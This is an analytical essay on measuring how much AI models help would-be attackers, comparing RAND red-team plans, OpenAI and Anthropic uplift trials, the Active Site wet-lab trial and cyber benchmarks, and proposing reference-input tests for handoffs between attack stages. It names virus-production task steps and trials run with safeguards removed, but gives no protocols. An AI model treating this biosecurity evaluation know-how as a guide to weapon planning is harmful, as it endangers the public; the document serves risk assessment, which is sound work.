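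The time limit alone can determine whether an exercise shows a benefit from AI. Suppose a group needs 60 hours to finish a workable plan without AI and 20 hours with it. With a 16-hour limit, neither group would finish, so the exercise would show no difference. With a 40-hour limit, only the AI group would finish, and AI would look decisive. With an 80-hour limit, both would finish, so completion rates would be the same even though the AI group took a third of the time. Evaluators should pick a limit that suits the attacker they are worried about and record when each group finishes. They should also count hours spent checking the model's answers or getting around its refusals, since a real attacker would lose that time too.

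The groups also need similar skills, including research skills. If only the AI group gets a lesson in using its tools, the trial measures the effect of the lesson as well as the effect of the model. Both groups need ordinary internet access. Incentives are harder to equalize, since people who know they are in the control group may put in less effort.

A trial that compares groups with and without access to a model estimates the average effect of offering that model to people like the participants, under the trial's conditions. It measures the effect of access rather than use, because participants may ignore the model. That is probably the right quantity for judging a release, since attackers can ignore the model too. If the model has its safeguards, the trial estimates what the public version adds, and if they are removed, it estimates what the model could add if the safeguards failed.

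### RAND's red teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, a US research organization, tested two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. They wrote four scenarios with different kinds of attackers and assigned each to three "red teams", a military term for people who play the enemy. One team per scenario had only the internet, and the other two also had one of the models each. The teams were allocated at random. Each team's three members had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours each, to write an operational plan.

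Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9. They scored the plans separately, met to discuss their disagreements and then gave final scores. The RAND team combined the biological and operational ratings with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts. A plan rated 3 on both gets 3.0, while one rated 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

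The plans written with AI averaged 3.30, and those written without it 3.52. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to carry out, so the task may have been too hard for modest help to make a visible difference. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the study could have detected a difference of about one point, and they wrote that their results could not disprove that a risk exists. Walsh (2024), discussing the study's limitations, quotes RAND as concluding that "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". That conclusion is too broad for a study of twelve teams to establish.

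The safeguards probably account for part of the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but some of its users said checking its answers cancelled out the time it saved.

RAND also added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with AI. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. RAND added the third, which was expert in language models but not in biology or operations, after seeing the other teams struggle to get useful answers. Three teams therefore worked on the same scenario with the same model, and they scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The language-model experts scored highest, 1.67 points above the internet-only team on that scenario. The gap between plans with and without AI was much smaller, at 0.22 points.

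The experts' chat logs and interviews indicated that their advantage came from reading the scientific literature carefully, not from the model. Their score is also somewhat inflated, because their plan had only four graders, who skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, the experts' plan would have lost first place to one that scored 5.11. Even so, differences between people probably mattered more in this study than access to AI, so the participants in a no-AI arm have to be closely matched to those in the AI arm.

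One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. It received the lowest biology rating of the four internet-only teams, and both AI teams on that scenario beat it. A reader who saw only that scenario might credit AI with a difference that came partly from that team's reluctance to accept the premise.

Another team's scores show a failed handoff. The team, which had AI, got 4.50 for operations, the third-highest of all 15 plans, but only 1.25 for biology. It had built its operational plan on biology that the graders found vague, confusing or wrong. The operations score alone did not reflect that the plan depended on an input that didn't exist, but the geometric mean of the two scores lowered the total to 2.37.

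RAND later published a more worried paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. It also recommends building benchmarks around the structure of the whole task. The examples are a reason for concern, but without a comparison group they don't measure uplift.

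### OpenAI's five separate tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with shorter tasks. It had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. It told the others that any use of generative AI, including AI features in search engines, would disqualify them, and a proctor watched the biologists' screens. The graders didn't know which answers came from people with GPT-4.

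Everyone completed five tasks, one for each stage: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the average by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions and the students used the standard version.

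Within each task, a participant who missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same section, because those steps could not have worked. The tasks themselves were not linked, because OpenAI based each one on a different biological agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a recipe. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed the handoffs between tasks. Participants never had to work from their own answer to an earlier task, so a mistake in the acquisition task could not affect the release task.

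Multiplying the stage results would still leave out the handoffs, because it would mean assuming that each answer was usable in the next stage. RAND's teams each wrote one connected plan, so graders could at least see when one part didn't fit the next.

### Anthropic's acquisition and protocol trials

Anthropic has found clearer gains with newer models. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans on the key steps of the route. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical failures (errors serious enough to defeat the plan). The text doesn't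 give group sizes or average scores, so readers can't judge how precise the result is.

Anthropic presents this as an update to an earlier experiment, evidently RAND's, that found no significant difference. Better models are a likely reason for the change, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had frustrated some of RAND's teams, allowed less time and used a more detailed rubric.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives more detail about a later trial. PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 "critical-failure gates", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview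 write five protocols on its own and included, for comparison, an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 that had its own control group of 11.

| Author of the protocol | Number | Average critical failures | Gates passed | Chance of passing all 18, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 69% | 0.1% |
| Person with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 63% | 0.03% |
| Person with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 76% | 0.7% |
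| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 | 78% | 1.1% |

The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's averages. The card reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, whose average appears only in a chart. No participant wrote a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Anthropic had set its threshold for notable capability at an average below 1.8.

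People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group could also spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. Each AI group should have a control group that worked under the same conditions, because comparing AI groups from different trials mixes changes in the model with changes in the people and the schedule.

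Mythos Preview working alone did about as well as the biologists who used it. Its five protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' protocols. This is weak evidence because there were only five runs, but it suggests that these biologists added little to what the model could write on its own.

### Counting critical failures

A protocol can earn a high score and still contain a fatal error. Suppose one protocol earns 88 of 96 points but fails a gate, while another earns 70 and fails none. The first scores higher, but only the second could work as written. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives average rubric scores, read off Anthropic's chart, of 27% for the control group and 68% for the model working alone. If those readings are right, the model's protocols earned about two-thirds of the points but still contained four fatal errors on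 average.

Longer answers can also raise average scores. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers containing more relevant details, but it could not tell whether they knew more or just wrote more down. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a later model lost points because its shorter answers skipped small steps that earned points under the rubric, though Anthropic did not think the model had become less capable. A gate is less sensitive to length because extra detail doesn't help a protocol that has a fatal error.

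RAND's geometric mean falls between the two approaches. It penalizes imbalance, but no plan can score zero because the lowest rating is 1. RAND defines a rating of 1 as entirely unworkable, yet a plan rated 1 for biology and 9 for operations would score 3.0, the same as a plan rated 3 on both.

Counting failures comes closer to testing whether a protocol passes every gate, but the count still understates how much an improvement matters. If all 18 gates were equally hard and failures were unrelated, cutting failures by about a third, from 6.6 to 4.3, would raise the chance of a protocol with no fatal errors 27-fold, from 0.03% to 0.7%. At Anthropic's mark of 1.8 failures, the chance would be 15%.

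Those percentages are only illustrations. If everyone failed the same gate, the true chance of passing them all would be zero, regardless of results on the others. If the errors came mostly from a few weak participants, the strong ones would have a better chance than the average suggests. Evaluators could settle this by publishing how many people in each group failed each gate. These counts would also show whether AI fixes the errors that stop most people or only those that many already avoid.

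Critical failures also differ in how easily someone could correct them. A gate guarantees failure only if people follow the protocol exactly as written. Someone who notices an error on the first attempt may lose a few days, while an error that stays hidden until the end could waste the whole effort. Counting critical failures treats both errors alike. A better rubric might record whether a competent person would discover each error in time, although this would require another judgment from graders.

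### Broader plans without a control group

The protocol trial had a control group, but nearly all of the task was one kind of work, so by the definitions used here it contained few handoffs. Anthropic's trials of broader plans have involved more handoffs but lacked a control group. In a second trial of Mythos Preview, for which the card describes no control group, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a complete scenario with the model's help. Outside experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This result doesn't show how much the model helped, because the graders had to guess what each person would have written without it.

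Judging uplift by participants' impressions is especially risky at handoffs. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One of them cautioned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Someone taking over work from another specialty is working outside their own field, so their report of how much the model helped is weak evidence.

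Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, describes a trial closer to a real attack chain. Each of the five teams had a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, highest in delivery and lowest in acquisition and production. Every plan still had critical gaps. The card again describes no teams working without AI, so the breakdown by stage reflects the participants' impressions.

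A separate chemistry trial did compare seven chemists using the model with three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but the card gives no scores, and one unusual result in a control group of three could change the average a great deal.

In a defensive exercise described in the card, six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an invented disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three nonspecialist teams beat all the specialist teams, and Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

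All six teams had the model, so nobody knows how far apart the specialists and nonspecialists would have been without it. Even if the teams had finished in random order, nonspecialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. To find out whether AI can replace a specialist, evaluators would need to compare nonspecialists who have AI with specialists who don't.

The exercise had no group working without AI, so the graders estimated how long the work would have taken without it. Their average was 72.5 working days, against two days for the teams, which implies a speedup of about 36 times. If the graders meant one person's working days, the speedup would be about 18 times, because each team had two people. Either would be a very large uplift, but both figures depend on how well experts can estimate the time needed for a plan that somebody else has already written.

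The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a repeat of the exercise with five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants told Anthropic that the task would have been impossible without the model. The graders of the previous exercise had estimated that a similar task would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. The participants may have meant that it was impossible in 16 hours, but the gap between the two answers shows how unreliable people's guesses about working without AI can be.

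Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch. The conclusion seems reasonable, since no expert rated the model at the level of a world-leading specialist. But few experts took part, and they did not always agree. Of three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and the third scored its uplift at zero. The card's section on these human-run tests reports no group that worked with only the internet.

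### Whether a plan says anything about an operation

The main objection to all these trials is that writing a coherent plan doesn't show that a group could carry it out. Mouton and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who points out that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. Anthropic similarly warns that even a perfect score on its virology protocol would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out. OpenAI found that detailed instructions were already easy to find online, yet biological attacks remain rare. RAND counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. This suggests that information is probably not the main obstacle.

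Planning still matters because it is where a group first has to fit the stages together. A plan has to specify what each stage will deliver and when, and what the next stage needs, so an expert can find a mismatch before anyone spends money or does physical work. RAND's team with the flawed biology had such a mismatch, which a test that gave each specialist a correct input would have missed.

A planning exercise mainly tests the first of the five jobs at a handoff, which is stating what the next stage needs, and part of the timing. Testing the other jobs mostly requires real outputs and real partners. Trials with physical work can test more of the jobs but usually cover fewer stages.

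A bad plan is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. If two stages of a plan don't fit together, the operation will fail unless somebody notices and changes the plan, whereas a plan with no visible faults may still fail for reasons no grader could have foreseen. The chance of a correction depends on both the people and the model. Reviewers of Mythos 5 found that it often identified scientific flaws in a request but carried out the request anyway, and that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors.

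The same reviewers described two weaknesses that matter especially for long chains. In long sessions, Mythos 5 tended to lose track of earlier constraints, so a late stage could rely on something an early stage had ruled out. Anthropic expects better prompting and software to fix much of this problem. Mythos 5 also underestimated how errors build up over a program with many steps. None of the published trials separates critical failures within a stage from those between stages, which makes it harder to tell how much these weaknesses matter.

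## Comparison with no-AI groups in laboratory work

People can write a good plan for work they could never carry out, so several groups have tested participants in real laboratories. Participants handle physical materials, and evaluators measure what they produce. These trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results of the largest, which comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit that studies AI in biology.

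### The Active Site trial

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Most participants were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and could retry each task as often as they liked. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use.

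The study randomly assigned 76 people to an internet-only group and 77 to a group that also had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Active Site had registered its main outcome in advance: success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved this. The table combines the ratios from the paper with completion rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

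| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

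The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1 (no effect). For the core tasks together, the data are compatible with AI either cutting completion by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI group's clearest gain was in growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days sooner. But this was the core task that most people could already do. Only 12 of the 77 people in the AI group assembled the DNA, so at most 16% could have completed the core sequence, even if everyone in the group had grown cells.

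### The pooled estimate and the 22 steps

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a registered outcome. It still gives a better idea of the likely effect than comparing four people with five, and it makes an effect much larger than 2.6-fold unlikely.

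Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to final success. A larger share of the AI group than of the no-AI group completed each step except the last step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps within a task build on each other. If 60 people in one group and 50 in the other start a task, and half of those remaining pass each later step, the first group will be ahead at every step even though it had an advantage only at the start. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI did make it easier to begin.

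The trial's milestones also show that partial credit can be a poor measure of progress, because people can sometimes succeed without reaching a milestone. In virus production, 10 people in the AI group reached the milestone but 14 met the criterion for success, so at least four succeeded without the result that was meant to come first. The two criteria measured different things. Active Site had also lowered the success threshold to a fifth of its original level after the trial, because it had supplied too little DNA for the original target. It made this change before anyone analyzing the data knew who had used AI.

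### Ordering materials

The trial came closest to measuring a handoff in DNA assembly. Participants first worked out on a computer which pieces of DNA they needed, then requested them from a stock that also contained useless ones. By the definitions used here, the request states what the next piece of work needs, although both parts of the work are biology. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner but asked for the right materials at a similar rate to the no-AI group, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

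In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the AI group's records. They found that the original coding had been too lenient. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 56 counted as having made a correct request, but many of them had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. According to laboratory notebooks, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method.

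That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on work was up to 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding. Of the 48 people who ordered materials and failed, 31 were using an approach that could not have worked. An analyst relying on the original coding would have blamed poor laboratory work for many failures that came from a bad choice made at the computer. These counts cover only the AI group, so they show where that group's attempts failed but not whether AI made the choice better or worse. They also show why evaluators should record which input people use, as well as which inputs they receive.

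### Fresh inputs for each task

Most tasks in the trial did not use the product of an earlier one. Participants did not make virus from the DNA they had assembled, because Active Site supplied finished DNA for that task. The RNA they measured came from an unrelated sample. Growing cells and producing virus were more closely connected, since both used the same type of cell and participants could attempt the second only after succeeding at the first. Safety was one reason for separating the tasks, and also one reason OpenAI used a different biological agent for each of its written tasks.

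Separating the tasks also produced more data. Of the 23 people who produced virus, 14 had not completed the DNA task. In a connected workflow, those 14 would have had no usable DNA of their own, so the trial could not have measured their skill at the later task.

However, the trial could not show whether DNA that passed its own test would have been usable, plentiful enough or ready in time for the next task. Participants also did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025) had warned in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that ready-made infrastructure could make a laboratory study overstate uplift, because real attackers might never reach the laboratory stage. They also noted that short studies could understate uplift, since attackers may have more time and stronger motivation. The trial therefore measured separate laboratory skills.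 Its figure for all three core tasks is the share of people who had all three skills, which is not quite the same as the share who could complete the work end to end.

### The people who completed all three tasks

Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives the share of people who would have completed all three if success at one task were unrelated to success at the others.

| Calculation | With AI | Internet only |
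|---|---|---|
| All three rates multiplied | 2.0% (1.5 people) | 1.2% (0.9 people) |
| Only the DNA and virus rates multiplied | 2.8% (2.2 people) | 2.2% (1.7 people) |
| Observed completion | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Across both groups, nine people completed the core tasks, almost four times as many as the first calculation predicts. Part of the difference arises because, under the trial's rules, everyone who produced virus had already grown cells, so multiplying by the cell-growing rate counts that obstacle twice. The second calculation leaves out that rate and predicts about four people, still fewer than half the observed number.

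Dropout explains a little more of the clustering, because people who left early tended to fail several tasks together. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the second calculation predicts 4.4 completions, and all nine actual completions came from this group. The rest of the clustering probably reflects ability or diligence. People who scored higher on a reasoning test, for example, were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Of those who produced virus, 39% also assembled the DNA, compared with 13% of everyone else.

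The same effect made Mueller's multiplied estimate too low for a mixed population of terrorist groups, and it can also distort estimates of uplift. Multiplying the three rates suggests that AI made completion 1.6 times as likely, but the observed ratio was 0.79. The observed ratio is very uncertain because there were only nine completions, but an analyst who had only the separate rates would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

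### Sample size and composite endpoints

A trial needs many participants to detect a difference between two low success rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level (two-sided) and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as Active Site had. Telling 25% from 50%, also a doubling, takes only about 55.

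Active Site had planned for much higher completion rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their forecasts were also too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it. With an observed completion rate of 6.6% without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

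A composite endpoint is an outcome that requires success at several tasks. It is closer to what an attacker needs than any single task, but each added task lowers the completion rate and makes a given uplift harder to detect. A composite can also hide opposing effects, such as better virus production and worse DNA assembly. Evaluators could still use it as the main outcome, but they should base the sample size on a pilot of the whole sequence, because experts may overestimate the success rate on every task.

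### Dropout and AI use in the control group

Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, 12 in the internet group and 13 in the AI group. The main analysis counted them as failing any task they had not already succeeded at. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison, because people may quit for reasons connected to their group, such as frustration at working without AI.

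Among the people who stayed, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. This was the only statistically significant difference in task completion, and Hong and colleagues had not corrected for testing several tasks. This comparison may be more relevant to a determined attacker, who would not give up after two weeks, but the groups are no longer purely random because it excludes people who left.

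The opposite problem is contamination, where people in the no-AI group use AI anyway. Active Site blocked AI tools on the participants' laptops and on the laboratory network, including AI summaries in search results. In a survey, 65 people in the internet group said they had never used AI during the study, four said they had used it once or occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change any conclusion.

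Contamination, meaning AI use in the no-AI group, usually makes uplift look smaller. If all 11 people in that group who admitted using AI or did not answer had benefited as much as the AI group did, a true difference of 10 percentage points would have appeared as about 8.5. This error is too small to explain the main result, unless many more people hid their AI use.

Over the eight weeks, each person's use in the AI group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and about 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who made full use of the models might have gained more, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

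### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) was a much smaller study whose steps depended more on one another. It recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. They had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. This took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before.

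On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed all three days. Most failures came on the second day, which one of four people passed without AI and three of five with it. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. If AI had no effect, a first-attempt difference at least this large in the AI group's favor would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists gave brief guidance to people who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

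Two participants, one in each group, passed every daily check, but the final test detected no protein. The daily checks mainly tested for bacterial growth, and bacteria can grow without making the protein. In a longer chain, either participant could have passed on a useless product while believing it worked.

An earlier version of the study, in which volunteers talked to the model and showed it their work on video, revealed another weakness. The model often told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. A written test would probably miss this kind of error, because nobody would be using the equipment.

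Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. The sample-size formula partly supports this, because detecting a rise from 0% to 10% takes about 70 people per group, while detecting one from 50% to 60% takes about 385. But a very hard task is informative only if some people with AI can complete it. They also recommend dividing the work into segments, each of which people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Active Site's trial did much of this, but doing so removed most of the links between tasks.

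### Larger gains on computer-based questions

Models from about the same period gave novices far more help with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

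The study's headline result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) for the accuracy of novices with AI compared with those without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. Active Site's 1.42 is a ratio of probabilities, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than it appears from the headline figures, though still large.

The difference can't be attributed to hands-on work alone, because the studies used different people and tasks. But most of the computer-based questions gave participants what they needed to begin and ended with an answer, which nobody had to turn into a working product. Participants with AI also remained overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored only about 45%, so someone who passed on every answer they felt sure of would often pass on an error.

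The one exception was a long virology task, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because everyone received the key scientific paper, so the AI group gained less from having a tool that could find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. If their main explanation is right, giving participants a good input can remove work that AI would have made easier.

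Newer computer-based tests still do not settle how AI-generated plans would perform in physical laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), a benchmark for designing DNA assembly, uses a simulator that reports the first error that would block the work. This result does not necessarily show whether the later steps would have succeeded, or whether the model's plan would improve results in a laboratory.

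### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics object that novices are the wrong group to study. People with some training can ask better questions and recognize bad answers, so they may benefit from a new AI model before novices do. Sandberg and Nelson's model also suggests that capable actors are more likely to be the perpetrators when an attack has many steps. A trial that finds little uplift for novices could then give false reassurance.

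One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), agrees that the trial directly tested only one threat and calls for trials with experts. These would be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Experts also differ widely in skill, so evaluators could have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

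Novices are still worth studying because they vastly outnumber experts and because, before this trial, researchers disagreed about how much novices could do unaided. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent misuse. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But most of that group failed at the other two core tasks.

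The same person can be an expert at one step of an attack chain and a novice at another. For example, a skilled intruder may know nothing about the machinery behind a network, and a biologist may not know how to buy equipment discreetly. Specialists working just outside their own field would therefore be the most useful participants in a test of handoffs, but none of these laboratory trials recruited them for that purpose.

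### Whether the results still apply

The other main objection is that the models are old. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the study. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could show greater uplift.

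The study's counts allow a rough estimate of what better advice might have done. If all 60 people who ordered materials had used a workable approach and succeeded as often as the 29 who did, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly were likely to be more careful in the laboratory as well. It also does not cover virus production, which only 18% of the AI group managed and which would then have been the hardest core task.

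METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check the predictions of faster tests. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. But four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, so even a regular series would lag behind the models in use.

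Repeating the trial would also be better than asking people how much AI helps. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

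## Separating help at handoffs from help within stages

Active Site supplied finished DNA for its virus task, so its trial measured the skills on either side of that handoff but not the handoff itself. To measure a handoff, evaluators have to run the later stage twice and change only its input.

### Reference inputs

Evaluators test a stage twice, once with the previous stage's real output and once with a reference input, a known-good substitute for that output. Dividing the first success rate by the second gives the share of success that remains after the handoff.

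In the example chain, a group without AI that has got into the network has a 20% chance of making its access usable and then a 30% chance of changing the physical process. It succeeds 6% of the time starting from its own access and 30% of the time starting from reference access, a ratio of 20%. With AI, these success rates are 22.5% and 45%, a ratio of 50%. AI therefore raises the success rate at the handoff by a factor of 2.5 and within the stage by a factor of 1.5.

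The result depends on how much of the handoff the reference input replaces. If evaluators supply working access but leave the group to find out what it connects to, they will count that remaining part of the handoff as stage work. They could also vary the input in steps, supplying the right material in its original form, then the same material converted, then a briefing as well. A jump in success at one step would suggest that the group had been failing at the part of the handoff that step replaced.

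*Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, by Rayner, Carter and colleagues, reports the same kind of test on a program from the early 1990s that translated spoken English into Swedish. Its speech recognizer handled 789 of 1,001 sentences acceptably, and the next component, which analyzed their meaning, produced an analysis for 706 of those (89.5%). When given correct transcripts of the 212 sentences the recognizer had got wrong, that component analyzed only 135 (63.7%), because sentences that were hard to recognize also tended to be hard to analyze.

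This can mislead evaluators. With correct transcripts for all 1,001 sentences, the analysis component succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 89.5% on the recognizer's successes. An evaluator who compared only these rates could wrongly conclude that the component worked better with the recognizer's output than with correct transcripts. Evaluators should instead take only the attempts that reached the earlier stage's exit milestone, and run the next stage on those attempts with both the real output and the reference input. Giving reference inputs to groups that failed earlier measures something else: how they would do if a broker or a better model removed the earlier obstacle.

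Cybersecurity tests use looser versions of the method. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, once with only the final goal and once with a series of questions leading up to it. The questions sometimes gave the model information it had missed. In one run, GPT-4o failed to identify the file containing a flaw, but the next question named the file, and the model then solved the task.

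Guidance had little consistent effect. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%, and the eight models together solved 35 tasks with guidance and 31 without. A difference of one or two tasks per model could easily be chance. The step limits also differed, with 15 steps for an unguided task and five per question for a guided one. Guidance may still have helped with harder tasks. No unguided model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with guidance, three attempts and a different interface, solved one that had taken just over two hours. These models are now old, so the study's design is more interesting than its scores.

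In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave their agent, ARTEMIS, hints of five strengths about four vulnerabilities that it had missed but human testers had found on a university network. With hints, ARTEMIS found each vulnerability at least once, so the team concluded that it had trouble recognizing flaws rather than exploiting them. But the agent had only one run per hint, and it found one flaw with a strong hint and a weak hint but not with the medium one. Several runs at each level would show whether the hint or luck made the difference.

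Some benchmarks already contain both parts of a reference-input test. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers finding a software flaw, demonstrating it and repairing it, and includes a separate benchmark for repair alone. If evaluators ran both on the same flaws, they could estimate how much a model's reliance on its own earlier work lowers its repair success.

### Handoff loss between AI agents

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) isolates the loss with a reference input and a further control. The tests use 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent plays eight rounds and remembers everything. In another, eight agents play one round each and pass on a note of at most 300 characters. The reference input is a note by the world's designer that states all the rules within the same limit. Scores run from 0 to 5.

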